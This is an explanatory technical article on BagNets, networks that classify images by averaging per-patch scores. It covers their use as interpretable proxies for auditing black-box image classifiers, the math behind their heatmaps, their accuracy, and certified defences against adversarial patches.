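# BagNets as interpretable proxies for explaining image classifiers

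## What does it mean to explain an image classifier with a second, simpler network?

A BagNet is a neural network that classifies an image by scoring many small patches of it separately and averaging the scores. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced the design. Because the scores are averaged, they show how much each patch contributed to the result. Some researchers use this property to study less transparent classifiers. They train a BagNet on the same task as the original classifier and examine it in the original's place, as a proxy.

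Suppose a carmaker buys a classifier that reports whether a camera frame contains a car, and an auditor has to find out which parts of the frame the answer depends on. The supplier lets the auditor submit images and read the outputs, but does not share the network's weights. A network that one can query but not inspect is called a black box. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, work in this setting and also assume that the auditor has the training data and knows the task. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for an informative audit, since the outputs are faithful to how the system would behave in use. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more. Outputs alone do not identify the pixels responsible for them.

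### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so a class $c$ with logit $S_c$ has probability $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so explaining one class's logit is not enough to explain its probability.

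Most of the networks discussed here compute their logits through convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of weights across its input and takes a weighted sum at each position. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the resulting grid and passes it to the next layer. The stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step; a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the grid. Pooling replaces a group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum. Each number in these grids is the output of a unit.

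A unit's receptive field is the region that can affect it. Le and Borji (2017) define this one layer at a time, as a region of the previous layer's output. For heatmaps, the relevant region is the part of the input image found by tracing back through all the earlier layers. This region grows quickly with depth and stride. One 3 by 3 convolution gives each unit a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A second widens it to 5 by 5, or to 7 by 7 if the first has a stride of 2.

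In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, a unit in the last layers can draw on most or all of the picture. The software library *receptive field*, which accompanies *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), lists the network's receptive field as 483 pixels across, while *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives 427. Both are larger than the usual input image, which is 224 pixels across. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that the pixels with real influence on a unit fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. Their influence follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, so distant pixels matter less but can still affect the unit. Here, "the full network" means a classifier of this kind that somebody wants to explain.

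### What a heatmap claims

A heatmap is a grid of numbers laid over an image, showing how much each region counts for or against a class. Strictly, it applies only to one image, one class and one network, and it does not explain why a region counts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, yet someone shown only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

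Someone with access to the weights can compute gradients, which measure how much the logit would change for a tiny change in each pixel. The auditor in the example cannot do this, because the calculation runs backwards through the network's layers. Occlusion needs only queries. The auditor covers one region at a time, submits the altered image and records how the output changes, though a single map takes many queries. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term post-hoc for methods that explain an already trained model, and distinguishes them from self-interpretable models, whose design makes the recognition process transparent. A BagNet is self-interpretable in this sense, since its heatmap is a step in its own calculation. So is the face-verification network in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and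 colleagues, 2025), which computes the similarity of two faces from similarities between patches as small as 28 by 28 pixels, in images of 112 by 112.

A self-interpretable model explains only itself, but an auditor wants to explain someone else's model. The proxy approach is to train a BagNet on the same task, read its heatmap, and assume that the full network relies on similar features. Suppose both networks classify an image as "car" and the BagNet's heatmap is brightest on a wheel. The heatmap shows exactly how much the wheel contributed to the BagNet's score, but the full network may have relied on the outline of the whole body. Whether a finding about the BagNet transfers, meaning that it also holds for the full network, is a separate empirical question.

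### Rudin's objection

Proxies are a type of surrogate model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which one trains an interpretable model to approximate a "teacher", for instance by using the teacher's outputs as training labels. The BagNet that Rosenzweig and colleagues use is less closely tied to the black box it explains, because the two share only the task and the training data. Criticisms of surrogates in general therefore apply to it at least as strongly.

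Rudin argues that an explanation model cannot match the original perfectly, because if it did, it would be the original in a readable form and nobody would need the black box. Every such explanation is therefore wrong somewhere. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the two models differ on some inputs, which may not be the ones an auditor cares about. Rudin also argues that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Those explanations account for answers the original never gave. The share of wrong explanations may be higher than a tenth, because the two models can also reach the same answer for different reasons.

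That last possibility is the more serious part of the objection, and Rudin illustrates it with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin answers that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores quite well even if COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) lend this some support in *Distill-and-Compare*. They trained transparent models to mimic proprietary risk scores and devised a statistical test for whether a data set lacks features that the black box used. The test indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked one or more of the features behind COMPAS, and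 a surrogate that lacks a feature can only approximate its effect through other features that correlate with it.

A BagNet receives the same pixels as the full network, but its design prevents it from using any feature wider than one patch. If the full network recognises a car by its overall shape, a BagNet can reach the same answer only through local details that tend to accompany that shape.

Researchers usually check a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the black box's, but this will not show whether the two models work the same way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that judge surrogates by this comparison. Rudin's discussion of the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that fit a given data set about equally well, suggests why matching outputs are weak evidence. The set may be large and contain models that work quite differently.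 Rudin uses this idea to argue that some accurate model is likely to be interpretable. But if many different models reach the same accuracy, equal accuracy is also a poor reason to think that two of them work alike.

She proposes replacing the black box with an interpretable model. An auditor may recommend that, but it does not explain what the classifier already in use is doing.

### Proposing and testing

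The reply to Rudin is to drop the claim that the proxy explains anything about the black box and to treat the proxy as a source of hypotheses. A bright patch in the BagNet's heatmap might suggest, for example, that similar patches also raise the full network's score for "car". The auditor tests this hypothesis by editing images and querying the full network. Rosenzweig and colleagues do this when they look for patches that mislead a driving classifier.

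Other research on explanation also separates suggesting hypotheses from testing them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a study of heatmaps for game-playing and similar agents, concludes that the maps cannot reliably support explanations by themselves and proposes interventions as the main way to test the hypotheses they suggest. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends above all that researchers test specific, falsifiable hypotheses. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) offers a philosophical defence, replying to Rudin that an approximate explanation can still be useful if it leads to hypotheses that people then check. Oh has scientific discovery in mind and restricts the argument to models that are open to inspection but too complex to follow, so as stated it does not cover the auditor's classifier, which cannot be inspected.

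Oh and Jin (2026) address a narrower question about science that fits the auditor's case better. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, they ask whether a faithful explanation of a reliable model tells a scientist how the world is structured. They argue that no degree of faithfulness or reliability is enough, because a model can match a phenomenon's outcomes without sharing its structure. The argument applies almost unchanged when the phenomenon is the full network and the model is a BagNet. Even if the BagNet predicts the full network's outputs well and its heatmap is perfectly faithful to the BagNet, the auditor can't conclude from this how the full network reaches its outputs. Oh and Jin allow that the explanation can suggest a hypothesis, provided that something other than the model and its explanation supports it, such as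 an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Such an experiment is easier for the auditor than for many scientists, since it takes one query to the full network.

This reply avoids Rudin's main objection. If the proxy is a poor guide, most of its candidates fail the test, and the auditor wastes some queries but makes no false claim about the full network. However, the full network may depend on something that no single patch contains. A search that starts from a BagNet's patches will miss it, so it never gets tested. Rudin's complaint that there are now two models to troubleshoot also still applies.

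### From bags of words to class activation maps

Classifiers that produce their own heatmaps are older than deep learning. They derive from the bag-of-words method for documents, which counts how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs and ignores word order. Brendel and Bethge describe how computer vision researchers adapted this method by extracting small local features from images, grouping similar ones into clusters, and treating each cluster as a "visual word". A classifier then classified each image from its visual word counts.

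If that classifier is linear, the heatmap comes free. Let $n_v$ be the number of times visual word $v$ occurs in the image and $w_{c,v}$ the weight of that word for class $c$. Then

$$S_c = \sum_v w_{c,v}\, n_v = \sum_p w_{c,v(p)},$$

where the second sum runs over the patches $p$ of the image and $v(p)$ is the word assigned to patch $p$. Each patch adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the rest of the image contains, and writing that amount at the patch's location gives an exact map. Such models and their extensions reached up to about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes; top-5 means that the correct class is among the model's five highest scores. AlexNet, an early deep network, reached 80.5%, and later networks went well beyond it. Their scores no longer split into separate contributions from patches.

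Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, recovered part of the old arithmetic with class activation maps. They removed the last, densely connected layers of several networks and put global average pooling there, which reduces each grid of the final convolutional layer to its average, followed by a linear classifier. Write $a_k(u)$ for the value of grid $k$ at cell $u$, and $w_{c,k}$ for the weight of that grid for class $c$. Leaving aside a constant factor and the bias term, the logit is

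$$S_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} \sum_u a_k(u) = \sum_u \underbrace{\sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k(u)}_{M_c(u)}.$$

This only swaps the order of the sums, so the map $M_c$ adds up exactly to the class score. Computing it takes a single pass through the network. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the image and drew boxes around the bright areas. With some hand-made rules for choosing boxes, their best network had a top-5 localization error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on the objects' positions.

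Class activation mapping needs the network's internal values, so it would not help the auditor. It can also change the network under study. Replacing AlexNet's final layers raised its top-1 error from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it only to 44.9%. The maps describe the altered network, which is presumably why *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) counts the method as a surrogate.

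The receptive field is the larger obstacle to locating evidence. The sum is exact over the cells of the last grid, but those cells are not pieces of the image. When a 14 by 14 map is enlarged to cover a 224-pixel image, each cell's value fills a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but that value may depend on pixels far outside the square. A cell over the grass can be bright because of a dog's head some distance away. The findings of Luo and colleagues suggest that nearby pixels usually have the most influence, which would help explain why the boxes land on objects as often as they do, but does not guarantee this for any particular cell. Brendel and Bethge criticize class activation maps because their relation to pixels is unclear. Their BagNets keep the linear arithmetic and limit the receptive field of each final unit to 33 by 33 pixels or fewer.

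## How does a BagNet produce a heatmap in a single forward pass?

To classify an image, a BagNet scores every patch for every class, so its heatmap is a by-product of classification. The user does not have to cut the image into patches because, as Brendel and Bethge explain in the notes to their code, a BagNet takes the whole image and its small receptive fields have the same effect.

### From ResNet-50 to BagNet

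ResNet-50 has an opening convolution, then 16 blocks in four stages, then a linear classifier. Each block applies a 1 by 1, a 3 by 3 and another 1 by 1 convolution, and adds the result to the block's input. A 1 by 1 convolution combines the values at a single grid position, so within the blocks, only the 3 by 3 convolutions widen the receptive field.

Brendel and Bethge therefore replaced most of the 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses BagNet-33 in a system for diagnosing a muscle disease, describes the resulting layout, in which the first block of each stage keeps its 3 by 3 convolution and the other blocks have only 1 by 1 convolutions. ResNet-50 starts with a 7 by 7 convolution and max-pooling, after which each unit depends on 11 by 11 pixels. BagNet-33 instead starts with a 1 by 1 and a 3 by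 3 convolution, after which each unit depends on 3 by 3 pixels. BagNet-17 also drops the 3 by 3 convolution from the last stage, and BagNet-9 drops it from the last two.

Besides limiting the network to smaller patches, these replacements reduce its number of weights, because a 3 by 3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1 by 1 convolution of the same width. At ResNet-50's usual layer widths, BagNet-33 loses about 7 million of roughly 25 million weights. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), which adapts BagNets to look for tiny objects in large images, compensates with 2.5 times as many convolution filters. Brendel and Bethge list no such compensation among their changes to ResNet-50. Their BagNets may therefore be less accurate than ResNet-50 partly because they have fewer weights, and not only because they use smaller patches.

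After the last stage the network holds 2,048 numbers, called features, for each patch, and a linear classifier converts them to class scores. Older bag-of-words methods first assigned each patch to a visual word. Brendel and Bethge left this step out because they saw no benefit for interpretability, so a BagNet has no fixed vocabulary of patches.

### Patch size and position

The size of the patches follows from two numbers that one can track through the layers. Let $r$ be the width of a unit's receptive field and $s$ the spacing, meaning the distance in input pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring units. A convolution with a $k$ by $k$ window and stride $t$ changes them to

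$$r' = r + (k-1)\,s, \qquad s' = t\,s.$$

If the convolution adds no padding, meaning no artificial border around its input, a grid $n$ cells wide shrinks to

$$n' = \left\lfloor \frac{n-k}{t} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

For BagNet-33 and an image 224 pixels wide, this gives:

| Layer | Window | Stride | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) | Grid width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 1 | 1 | 224 |
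| Opening, 1 by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 224 |
| Opening, 3 by 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 222 |
| Stage 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 110 |
| Stage 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 54 |
| Stage 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 8 | 26 |
| Stage 4 | 3 | 1 | 33 | 8 | 24 |

BagNet-33 scores a 24 by 24 grid of patches (576 in total), each 33 by 33 pixels, with a new patch starting every 8 pixels. BagNet-17 uses a 1 by 1 convolution instead of the last 3 by 3 one, so its receptive field stays at 17 pixels and its grid at 26 by 26.

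One can check most of this against published figures. A 3 by 3 convolution widens the receptive field by twice the current spacing, so the steps from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels require spacings of 1, 2, 4 and 8. These spacings determine the strides of the first three stages, but not the padding or the stride of the last stage. Rosenzweig and colleagues ran BagNet-17 on images of 100 by 160 pixels and report a heatmap of 11 by 18 cells. This matches a network with no padding and a stride of 1 in the last stage, where the height shrinks from 100 to 98, 48, 23 and finally 11, and the width from 160 to 158, 78, 38 and 18. With padding, the heatmap would have been 13 by 20 cells, and with a stride of 2 in the last stage, 6 by 9.

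Because the convolutions add no padding, the edges of the image affect the output less than the middle does. In each direction, 24 patches of 33 pixels, starting 8 pixels apart, span $33 + 23 \times 8 = 217$ pixels, so the bottom seven rows and rightmost seven columns of a 224-pixel image have no effect. A pixel near the middle belongs to between 16 and 25 patches, while the top left pixel belongs to only one.

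The overlap also explains why BagNets process the whole image at once. The 576 patches contain about 627,000 pixels in total, more than 12 times as many as the image. Running the network on each patch separately would give the same patch scores but repeat most of the work. A convolution over the whole image computes each intermediate value once and reuses it across overlapping patches.

Laying the heatmap over the image requires accounting for the spacing of the patches. Counting from zero, cell $i$ along one side describes pixels $8i$ to $8i+32$, so its centre is at pixel $8i+16$. Stretching the 24 by 24 grid over the whole image, as Zhou and colleagues did with class activation maps, would shift the outermost cells away from the centres of their patches, by about 12 pixels at the top and left and about 19 at the bottom and right. This could move the bright spot for a wheel 20 pixels across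 off the wheel.

Shifting the image by one pixel and running the network again scores patches between the original ones, which gives a finer map. Covering all the offsets within an 8 by 8 square takes 64 runs. However, the added patches did not contribute to the network's original answer.

### The layer swap

Let $x_i$ be patch $i$ of $N$ patches, $f(x_i)$ its 2,048 features, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ the weights and bias of the linear classifier for class $c$. A standard ResNet averages the features first and then applies the linear classifier. As with class activation maps, one can reverse the order, because both steps are linear:

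$$S_c = w_c \cdot \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \right) + b_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \underbrace{\big( w_c \cdot f(x_i) + b_c \big)}_{\ell_c(x_i)}.$$

Averaging leaves the bias unchanged because it is the same for all $N$ patches. The patch logit $\ell_c(x_i)$ is the score that patch $i$ gets for class $c$. The patch logits for one class, arranged on the grid, form that class's heatmap.

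A network that averages the patch features before applying the linear layer returns the correct class scores but never computes the patch logits. Rosenzweig and colleagues therefore swap these last two layers and save the linear layer's output before averaging it. The swap needs no retraining and changes the class scores only by rounding errors. A single forward pass then produces a heatmap for every class.

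The extra computation is modest. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 576 patches, the linear layer needs about 1.2 billion multiplications instead of about 2 million. A map for a single class requires only that class's patch logits, which take about 1.2 million multiplications.

The swap fails if a nonlinear step comes between the features and the class score. Brendel and Bethge mention an earlier network by Oyallon and colleagues that also used small patches, of 14 by 14 pixels, but put a nonlinear classifier on top. Although its features are local, its final score does not divide into one contribution per patch. Taking the maximum over patches instead of the average would cause a similar problem, because a maximum and a weighted sum generally cannot be swapped. The softmax is also nonlinear, so it has to come last.

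### A small example

Suppose an image has only four patches and the network distinguishes two classes, "car" and "no car". The patch logits might be as follows.

| Patch | "Car" | "No car" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Window of a building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sky | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The image's logits are the averages, 2 for "car" and 1 for "no car". Softmax converts them to probabilities:

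$$P_{\text{car}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73, \qquad P_{\text{no car}} \approx 0.27.$$

Each patch adds a quarter of its "car" logit to the image's "car" logit, so the wheel patch contributes 1.5 of the image's total of 2.

The heatmap for "car" has the same value, 1, at the building's window and on the road. But the road makes the answer "car" more likely, while the window makes it less likely because its value in the "no car" heatmap is even higher. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a map of the differences is a better guide to the answer than either class's map alone. With 1,000 classes, no single difference map covers every comparison. Subtracting the heatmap of a rival class, such as the one with the second-highest score, shows which patches raised one class's score more than the other's.

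A BagNet averages logits, so one very strong patch can outweigh several weak ones. Averaging probabilities instead would hide most of the wheel's influence, since a probability cannot rise above 1 however high the patch logit is. Taken alone, the four patches would have probabilities for "car" of about 0.998, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.73, which average to 0.53.

Training also uses the average of the patch logits. Brendel and Bethge trained their BagNets on ordinary ImageNet labels, which identify what an image contains but not where it is, so training penalises the network only for misclassifying the whole image. A patch of grass can therefore acquire a high logit for "cow" if grass helps the network classify images correctly. This makes the heatmap useful for finding misleading correlations, but it also means that a bright patch may not contain the object.

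### Accuracy and speed on ImageNet

In 2019, Brendel and Bethge reported a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% for BagNet-33. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, the same as AlexNet, although each of its patches covers little more than half a percent of the image. They used a standard software library's default ImageNet training script and settings, so these figures do not depend on elaborate tuning.

The BagNets were slow for their size, processing about 155 images of 224 by 224 pixels per second at every patch size, compared with about 570 for ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge attribute this to the reduced downsampling. ResNet-50 shrinks its grid early and ends with 7 by 7 positions, while BagNet-33 ends with 24 by 24. BagNet-33 has three to four times as many positions as ResNet-50 in each of the first three stages, and nearly 12 times as many in the last. Its 1 by 1 convolutions require less computation, but this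 offsets only part of the increase.

Later accuracy figures come from research on adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a classifier fail when placed in a scene. Such a pattern can affect only the BagNet features whose receptive fields overlap it. *DetectorGuard* (2021) used BagNets for this reason to protect object detectors. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) retrained BagNets from scratch on ImageNet with a more recent ResNet training recipe, and also built restricted versions of ViT-B, a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the image into squares, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between tokens in a step called attention. In the smallest restricted version, attention reaches only the four tokens of a 32 by 32 pixel square. Xiang and colleagues measured the accuracies below without any defence switched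 on.

| Network | Region each feature can see | Top-1 accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 67.3% | 192 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 73.0% | 192 |
| BagNet-45 | 45 × 45 pixels | 74.7% | 185 |
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 80.1% | 296 |
| Restricted ViT-B | 32 × 32 pixels | 72.7% | 167 |
| ViT-B | whole image | 83.7% | 192 |

Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-scoring class, so the numbers in the table are not comparable with the top-5 results from 2019. BagNet-33 scores about 7 percentage points below ResNet-50. BagNet-45, which uses wider patches, scores less than 2 points higher than BagNet-33.

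The restricted transformer's accuracy suggests that much of this gap is due to patch size. ViT-B is clearly more accurate than ResNet-50 when both use the whole image, but it does only about as well as BagNet-33 when each of its features is limited to 32 by 32 pixels. The comparison is loose because the transformer started from pretrained weights and its patches do not overlap.

ResNet-50 was about 1.5 times as fast as the BagNet in the measurements by Xiang and colleagues, compared with 3.7 times in 2019. Xiang and colleagues used different hardware and included the time for loading images, which probably hides part of the difference. Either speed is fast enough for an auditor who wants a few thousand heatmaps.

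### Transformers with patch scores

Several newer designs try to give transformers a similar heatmap. This is difficult because attention mixes information between tokens, so after a few layers each token may contain information from the entire image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which stops image tokens from exchanging information through attention. Only a separate classification token collects information from them, purely by addition. The class logit is therefore a sum of contributions from individual tokens, and applying the linear classifier to each contribution gives a heatmap, much as in a BagNet.

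The larger HiT reached a top-1 accuracy of 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for DeiT3-B, a standard transformer trained with a similar recipe. Its accuracy fell to 71.5% without token pooling, which averages neighbouring tokens in groups of four so that later tokens draw on larger regions. In another variant, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced this averaging with a 3 by 3 convolution, and accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same number of training epochs. They point out that the convolution mixes information between tokens and so compromises the explanation. BagNets have a similar trade-off, since larger patches improve accuracy but make it less clear where the evidence came from.

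HiT's contributions are also less independent than a BagNet's patch logits. In a simplified one-layer version, patch $i$ contributes $a_i(x)\,v(x_i)$. The vector $v(x_i)$ depends only on the patch, but the attention weight $a_i(x)$ comes from a softmax over all the tokens. Changing a patch of sky so that it receives more attention lowers the weights of the other patches, which changes the contribution of an untouched wheel. The contributions still add up exactly to the logit, but they don't describe what each patch would contribute in a different image.

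Other designs preserve less of the locality. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a transformer for medical images, also divides each class logit into one term per patch, but it computes these terms from last-layer tokens, which already contain context from other patches. The terms therefore trace the evidence back to the input only approximately. Class activation maps have the same weakness. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with attention for photographs of the retina and reads its heatmap from the layer before the final average. It reports more localized maps than a ResNet-based version, but attention can carry information between positions, so a cell in its map may depend on more than one patch.

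In the later results, models that score patches reach about 67% to 75% top-1 accuracy, compared with 80% to 84% for the full networks in the same experiments. Among the models at the upper end of that range, only BagNet-45 computes each patch's score from that patch alone.

### What the strongest patches show

To find out which image features their BagNets use, Brendel and Bethge ran the network on all the validation images and picked out the patches with the highest logits for a given class. They did this separately for images that belong to the class and images that do not. The patches from the second group are likely to cause mistakes.

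For the tench, a large freshwater fish, the strongest patches often show fingers in front of a greenish background. Many ImageNet photographs of tench show an angler holding up the catch, so fingers predict the label well even though they are not part of the fish. BagNets recognise book jackets mainly by their text, and so confuse them with T-shirts and websites that carry text. Flamingo patches show beaks, and storks have similar ones. For "groom", the decisive detail is where the suit meets the neck. Typewriter keys often count as evidence for a handheld computer.

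These examples are extremes, and a BagNet-33 averages 576 patches. Another experiment suggests that the extremes have limited influence. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch logit with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it did not, which removes all differences in strength. For some thresholds, the top-5 accuracy of BagNet-33 stayed within 3 to 4% of its original value. The number of patches that favour a class therefore carries most of the information. An auditor who looks only at the brightest few patches may overlook a weaker pattern, such as road texture, that affects the answer because it appears in many patches.

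The full heatmaps, which show every patch of an image, give a more balanced view. In ten randomly chosen test images, Brendel and Bethge found most of the evidence around the shapes of objects or on telling details, such as the eyes and legs of animals and the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin. They add that the BagNets largely ignored backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer. Ten images are too few to support a general rule, and the fingers and green backgrounds in the tench photographs are evidence against it.

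Heatmaps can also help explain errors. BagNet-33 classified one image of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", a green apple, because of patches showing the edges of green cucumber pieces, which look like apples in a 33-pixel window. In an image labelled "miniskirt", prominent lettering led to the classification "book jacket", and parts of a thimble resembled a gas mask when viewed in isolation. VGG-16, which is not restricted to small patches, misclassified the same images, though not necessarily because of the same patches.

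## What does the small receptive field guarantee about the heatmap?

When BagNet-33 mistakes the edge of a cucumber for an apple, one can attribute the mistake to particular patches, because nothing outside a patch can affect that patch's score. The architecture guarantees this for any image, whatever the network learned in training.

### Exact sums and independent patches

A BagNet's patch logits average exactly to the image logit, as the layer swap showed. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), a defence against adversarial patches, computes logits for the cells of a ResNet-50's feature map, and these also average exactly to the image's logits. But as with class activation maps, each cell's logit doesn't depend only on a small patch of the image.

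A BagNet's patch logit $\ell_c(x_i)$ depends only on the $q$ by $q$ pixels of patch $i$. The function $\ell_c$ is also the same for every cell, because a convolution uses the same weights at each position and a BagNet adds no padding. A patch therefore gets the same score wherever it appears and whatever surrounds it. Rosenzweig and colleagues say this locality is a more important reason than speed for choosing a BagNet.

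Part of an image is guaranteed to keep its scores in a new position only if it lines up with the grid in the same way. A wheel that moves 8 pixels to the right keeps its scores, one cell further along. If it moves 3 pixels, the grid cuts it in different places and the scores can change. Pasting a patch into a new position can also change the scores of neighbouring cells. In a BagNet-17, a pasted 17-pixel patch can fill one cell's receptive field exactly, but it also overlaps the receptive fields of up to 24 other cells. The patch's weight in the average also depends on the size of the image. BagNet-33 scores 576 patches in a 224-pixel image and 2,704 in a 448-pixel one, so the same patch logit counts for less than a quarter as much in the larger image.

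Independence from context also determines how larger edits combine. Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ be changes to regions of an image $x$ that are more than $q$ pixels apart. For a BagNet-$q$, Brendel and Bethge state that

$$S_c(x) - S_c\Big(x + \sum_j \delta_j\Big) = \sum_j \big( S_c(x) - S_c(x + \delta_j) \big).$$

In words, the effect of making all the changes together is the sum of their separate effects. This holds because a change affects only the patches that overlap it, and no $q$ by $q$ patch can overlap two regions that far apart. At most one of the changes therefore affects any given patch logit, and its effect is the same whether or not the others are made. Averaging over the patches gives the equation. For BagNet-33, a horizontal or vertical gap of 32 untouched pixels would already be enough, since a patch that reached both regions would have to span at least 34 pixels.

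So if covering a car's front wheel lowers the "car" logit by 0.4 and covering its distant rear wheel lowers it by 0.3, covering both lowers it by exactly 0.7. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because a BagNet counts the evidence from each wheel regardless of whether there is also a frame and a saddle.

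The equation holds for logits but not for probabilities. Suppose the logit for "car" exceeds the logit for "no car" by 3, and two distant regions each contribute half of this difference. Removing the evidence from one region reduces the probability of "car" from 0.95 to 0.82. Removing it from both reduces the probability to 0.50, a fall more than three times as large.

### Why a full network lacks these properties

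Suppose a unit in a full network has the value $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ is 1 if the front wheel is visible and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for the rear wheel. With both wheels visible, the unit's value is 1. Covering either wheel reduces it by 1, and so does covering both, although the separate effects add up to 2. A BagNet can contain such a unit only if both wheels fit into one patch. In a full network, a unit can combine details from opposite sides of the image, so the effect of one detail can depend on any other.

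Position matters in a full network partly because of padding. ResNet-50's receptive field is wider than the image, so every cell in its last grid also takes in some of the padding around the image, and the amount on each side depends on the cell's position. Rosenzweig and colleagues cite earlier studies that found networks sensitive to position, including one in which pasting an object into an image affected the detection of other objects far away.

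*PatchGuard* measures how far local changes spread. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with adversarial patches covering 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share of cells in the network's 7 by 7 grid whose highest logit was for a wrong class rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. A square patch of this size touches at most 9 of the 49 cells, or 18%, when the grid is laid over the image, so many of the cells that switched to a wrong class must have been outside the patch.

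A BagNet would also lose these guarantees with some common additions, such as normalisation across the whole image. If the network divided every patch score by the image's average score, a wheel patch with a score of 6 would count as 3 when the average is 2, but only as 1.5 if a bright advertisement elsewhere raised the average to 4. Batch normalisation, which ResNets and BagNets use, preserves the guarantees after training because it then applies fixed constants. In training mode, it computes those constants from the current batch, so the heatmap scores depend on other images.

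Attention has a similar effect, because it mixes information between patches. A nonlinear layer after pooling would leave the features local, and shuffling them would still not change the result, because their average does not depend on their order. But the layer could contain the two-wheel unit described above, with $a$ and $b$ taken from the pooled features. The wheels would then interact however far apart they were.

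### A limit on small alterations

The same additivity limits how much a small altered region can affect the answer. Several defences against adversarial patches use this limit to certify images, which means proving that no altered square of a given size can change the answer, wherever it is placed. If patches are $q$ pixels wide and spaced $s$ pixels apart, a square $p$ pixels wide overlaps at most $\lceil (p+q-1)/s \rceil$ of them in each direction. A 32-pixel square, about 2% of the image, can therefore affect at most 64 of BagNet-33's 576 patches. This does not protect an ordinary BagNet, because patch logits have no upper limit, and a single patch logit of 5,760 would add 10 to the image logit. The defences therefore also restrict the influence of each patch. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) train a BagNet-like network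 that adds up patch scores, each either 0 or 1. An attacker who controls $k$ patches can at worst make all $k$ count for a wrong class and none for the right one, so the answer is safe if the right class leads every other class by more than $k$ among the remaining patches. Metzen and Yatsura certified correct answers for 60% of test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, against altered squares of 5 by 5 pixels. *PatchGuard* instead discards the block of patches with the most evidence for each class, and certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against squares covering 2% of the image. A later defence, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the input image and so works with any classifier. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) builds on it, but in *PatchCURE* Xiang and colleagues report that such methods need at least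 ten times as much computation as an undefended model.

### Patches and pixels

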